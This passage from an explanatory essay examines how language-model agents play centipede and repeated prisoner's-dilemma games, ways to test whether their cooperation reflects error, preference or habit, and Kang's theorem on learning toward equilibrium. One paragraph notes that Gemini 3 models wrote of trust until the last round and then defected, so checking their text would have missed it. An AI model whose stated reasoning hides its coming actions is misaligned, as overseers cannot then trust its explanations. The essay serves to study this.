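### Telling an error from a preference

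Final-round cooperation, like a pass at node 4 of the reference game, is an error only if it goes against what the principal wants. None of the standard prompts in the three main studies included an instruction for the models to maximise their own payoffs. Affonso gave the rules and asked for a move, and Saponara and colleagues asked for the choice the model most preferred. Pal and colleagues told the models that their final reward was their total number of points, but did not tell them to maximise it.

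Even when the cooperation is clearly an error, knowing the reason for it helps an operator predict what the agent will do when the payoffs or instructions change. The agent may have misjudged the payoffs, it may give weight to the other player's payoff or to fairness, or training may have given it a habit of choosing whatever looks cooperative, with little regard for the consequences.

#### Changing what is at stake

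An operator can separate these explanations by changing what the other player gains. Suppose player 2 in the reference game values each unit that player 1 gets at a fraction *w* of one of its own. Passing at node 4 gives player 2 16 units less and player 1 56 units more, so player 2 should pass if *w* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. If the operator reduces player 1's gain to 20, player 2 should pass only if *w* is above 0.8. The operator can therefore estimate *w* from the gain at which the agent switches from passing to taking. If the agent still passes when player 1 gains nothing, it is not passing for player 1's benefit.

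The same calculation counts against simple altruism as an explanation of how Claude Opus 4.6 played. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by only 1 and raises the other player's by 4. An altruist should be more willing to cooperate with defectors, but Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated after the opponent had defected. Its play looks more like reciprocity, whether as a preference or as a habit.

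Pal and colleagues varied the cost of cooperation from 0 to 10 points while keeping the benefit to the other player at 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as the cost rose. At every cost below 10, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated unless the opponent had just exploited it. It did so whether the chance of the game ending after each round was 1 percent or 50 percent. These games had no fixed last round, so cooperation could bring later gains, but a player weighing those gains against the present cost should have responded to at least one of the two changes. Claude Sonnet 4's cooperation in these games therefore looks more like habit than calculation.

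Multiplying every payoff by ten is a less useful test because it doesn't change an altruist's choice and may not make a language model more careful.

#### Changing the instructions

Pal and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the prompt of a repeated game with no known end. When the sentence was "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost all the time. So these models usually cooperate even though they are able to defect.

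But the models may not have calculated what would maximise their points, since two players who always defect earn only a third as much as two who cooperate. The instruction may instead have replaced a tendency to cooperate with a tendency to compete. Adding the same instruction to a game with exactly ten rounds would be more informative, because an agent that reasoned about its payoffs could cooperate for most of the game and defect near the end.

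#### Last moves

An operator can remove the agent's uncertainty about what its opponent will do by starting the agent at the last move. Nodes 5 and 6 in the game that Saponara and colleagues used are close to this situation. GPT-5.1 passed at node 6 of the fair-end game, giving up 40 to raise the other player's payoff by 80, but it usually took near the end of the zero-end game. It also did well on the comprehension test. A preference for equal payoffs or a larger joint payoff explains these results better than a misreading of the game or a fixed habit of passing.

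The last node of the zero-end game is a good test for plain error, because taking gives the players 60 and 180 while passing gives them nothing. The fitted curves for the eight models still show a 7 to 10 percent chance of passing there for the two profiles in the table. Caring about either player's payoff can't explain that, although an extreme dislike of inequality could. These figures are also averages across models that may differ widely, and three of the models did poorly on the comprehension test.

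The fair ending combines two meanings of fairness, a larger joint payoff and a more equal split, which conflict at node 4 of the reference game. Passing there raises the joint payoff from 40 to 80 but widens the gap between the players from 24 to 48. An agent that cares about the joint payoff should pass, while an agent that mainly wants equality should take.

#### Asking the agent

At earlier nodes, a pass may be a sensible response to the agent's beliefs. At node 3, passing raises player 1's expected payoff only if the chance that player 2 will pass at node 4 is above 1/7. An operator could ask player 1 to estimate that chance. If it answers 30 percent, passing follows from that belief, though the belief may be inaccurate. If it answers 5 percent and passes anyway, the belief doesn't explain the move.

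However, a language model may not act on the beliefs it states. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) cites experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which models' choices were systematically inconsistent with the probabilities they gave.

Stated preferences have a similar problem. When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the six division choices without a profile, the answers depended on the order of the options. GPT-5.4 changed from selfish to cooperative when told to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own. The social preferences the models expressed in this test did not predict how they played the centipede game.

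#### Reading the agent's explanation

Affonso counted words in the text that models wrote before choosing. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 0.2 times for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training led its models to value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that the design can't rule out the simpler explanation that the models are not inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

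Word counts aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. A model that learned to cooperate by habit may well have learned to talk about fairness at the same time. The explanations an agent writes may also give little warning of what it will do later. The Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation up to round 9, and switched to words such as "defect" only in round 10. An operator who checked the text for such words mid-game could have missed the coming defection.

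An agent's explanation is more useful when the operator can test it. If an agent writes that it passed because player 1 would gain, the operator can remove the gain and see whether the agent still passes.

### Whether learning leads agents to equilibrium

Kang gives a theoretical reason to expect some of these departures to fade as agents gain experience with each other. Kang proves that agents that learn and respond reasonably will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, without any special training. In each round of this game, the agents choose simultaneously and then see what everyone did.

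#### The assumptions and the proof

The theorem makes two main assumptions about the agents. First, they start with beliefs that do not rule out anything that could actually happen, and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Second, from some point on, each agent's plan is nearly the best one given its beliefs, however strictly we define "nearly". An agent may play badly for a long time before that point.

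The proof starts from a result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962), which implies that the agents' forecasts become accurate for the course that play actually takes. The agents don't have to learn what the others would do in situations that never arise. Once an agent's forecasts are accurate, a plan that is nearly optimal given those forecasts is also nearly optimal against the real opponents. When this is true of every agent, play from then on closely resembles a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

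In Kang's model, a language-model agent draws one guess about its opponent's strategy at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each possibility is, and chooses the best reply to that guess. This reply may not be the best action given everything the agent believes, but with payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two independent guesses would differ. The loss is at most 0.18 if the agent gives 90 percent to one strategy and 10 percent to another, and at most about 0.02 if it gives them 99 and 1 percent.

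The loss disappears only if the agent eventually becomes confident. To ensure that it does, Kang assumes that the agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one, and that experience eventually rules out every listed strategy that would require a different reply. The theorem also excludes a class of games, including rock-paper-scissors, in which learning can conflict with replying well.

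Kang also ran simulations with Qwen3.5-27B in five repeated games and reports that the results agree with the theory. In the version that planned ahead, the model chose the opponent's strategy from a prepared list. A separate procedure then simulated the possible replies and picked the best one. The model therefore had considerable help, and an agent without it may not satisfy the theory's assumptions.

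#### Finite games

The theorem does not apply to a game with a known last round. It guarantees good play eventually but puts no limit on how long that takes, so a ten-round game may end long before then. It also does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation in every round can be an equilibrium outcome if the players are patient.

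The theory can cover the reference game if two agents play it endlessly, submit complete plans each time, and see each other's plans afterwards. Kang proves a separate result for short-sighted agents, which predict the opponent's next choice and respond as if each game stood alone. They eventually reach an equilibrium of the single game, so player 1 ends up taking at node 1.

Agents that plan ahead could instead settle on passing at every node, with player 1 going back to taking immediately if player 2 ever takes. Player 2 then gets 16 in every game if it keeps passing, or 32 once and 1 in every later game if it takes. It should keep passing if it values a payoff in the next game at more than 16/31, or about 52 percent, of the same payoff now. More far-sighted agents may therefore end up further from the backward induction outcome.

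If the agents saw only each other's moves, they might never learn enough to leave that outcome, because player 2's plans would stay hidden.

#### Lasting errors

The theorem allows errors only if they eventually stop or become too rare to matter. An agent that slips in 1 percent of rounds forever keeps losing a small amount on average, so it fails the second assumption once we set the margin below that amount. A faulty type also fails the assumption, unless its fixed rule is a nearly optimal reply to the other agents.

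A healthy agent can still learn to predict a faulty one and respond well to it, if the healthy agent did not rule out the faulty agent's rule at the start. But the theorem no longer implies that the two agents will approach an equilibrium.

It is unclear how many current models meet the second assumption. In tests by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 kept using a rule that was not an equilibrium strategy in games that could end after any round. But the model saw only the previous round's result and was asked for a single letter, so it had little to learn from. A fairer test would let agents play the same opponent for hundreds of rounds and check whether their replies improve.
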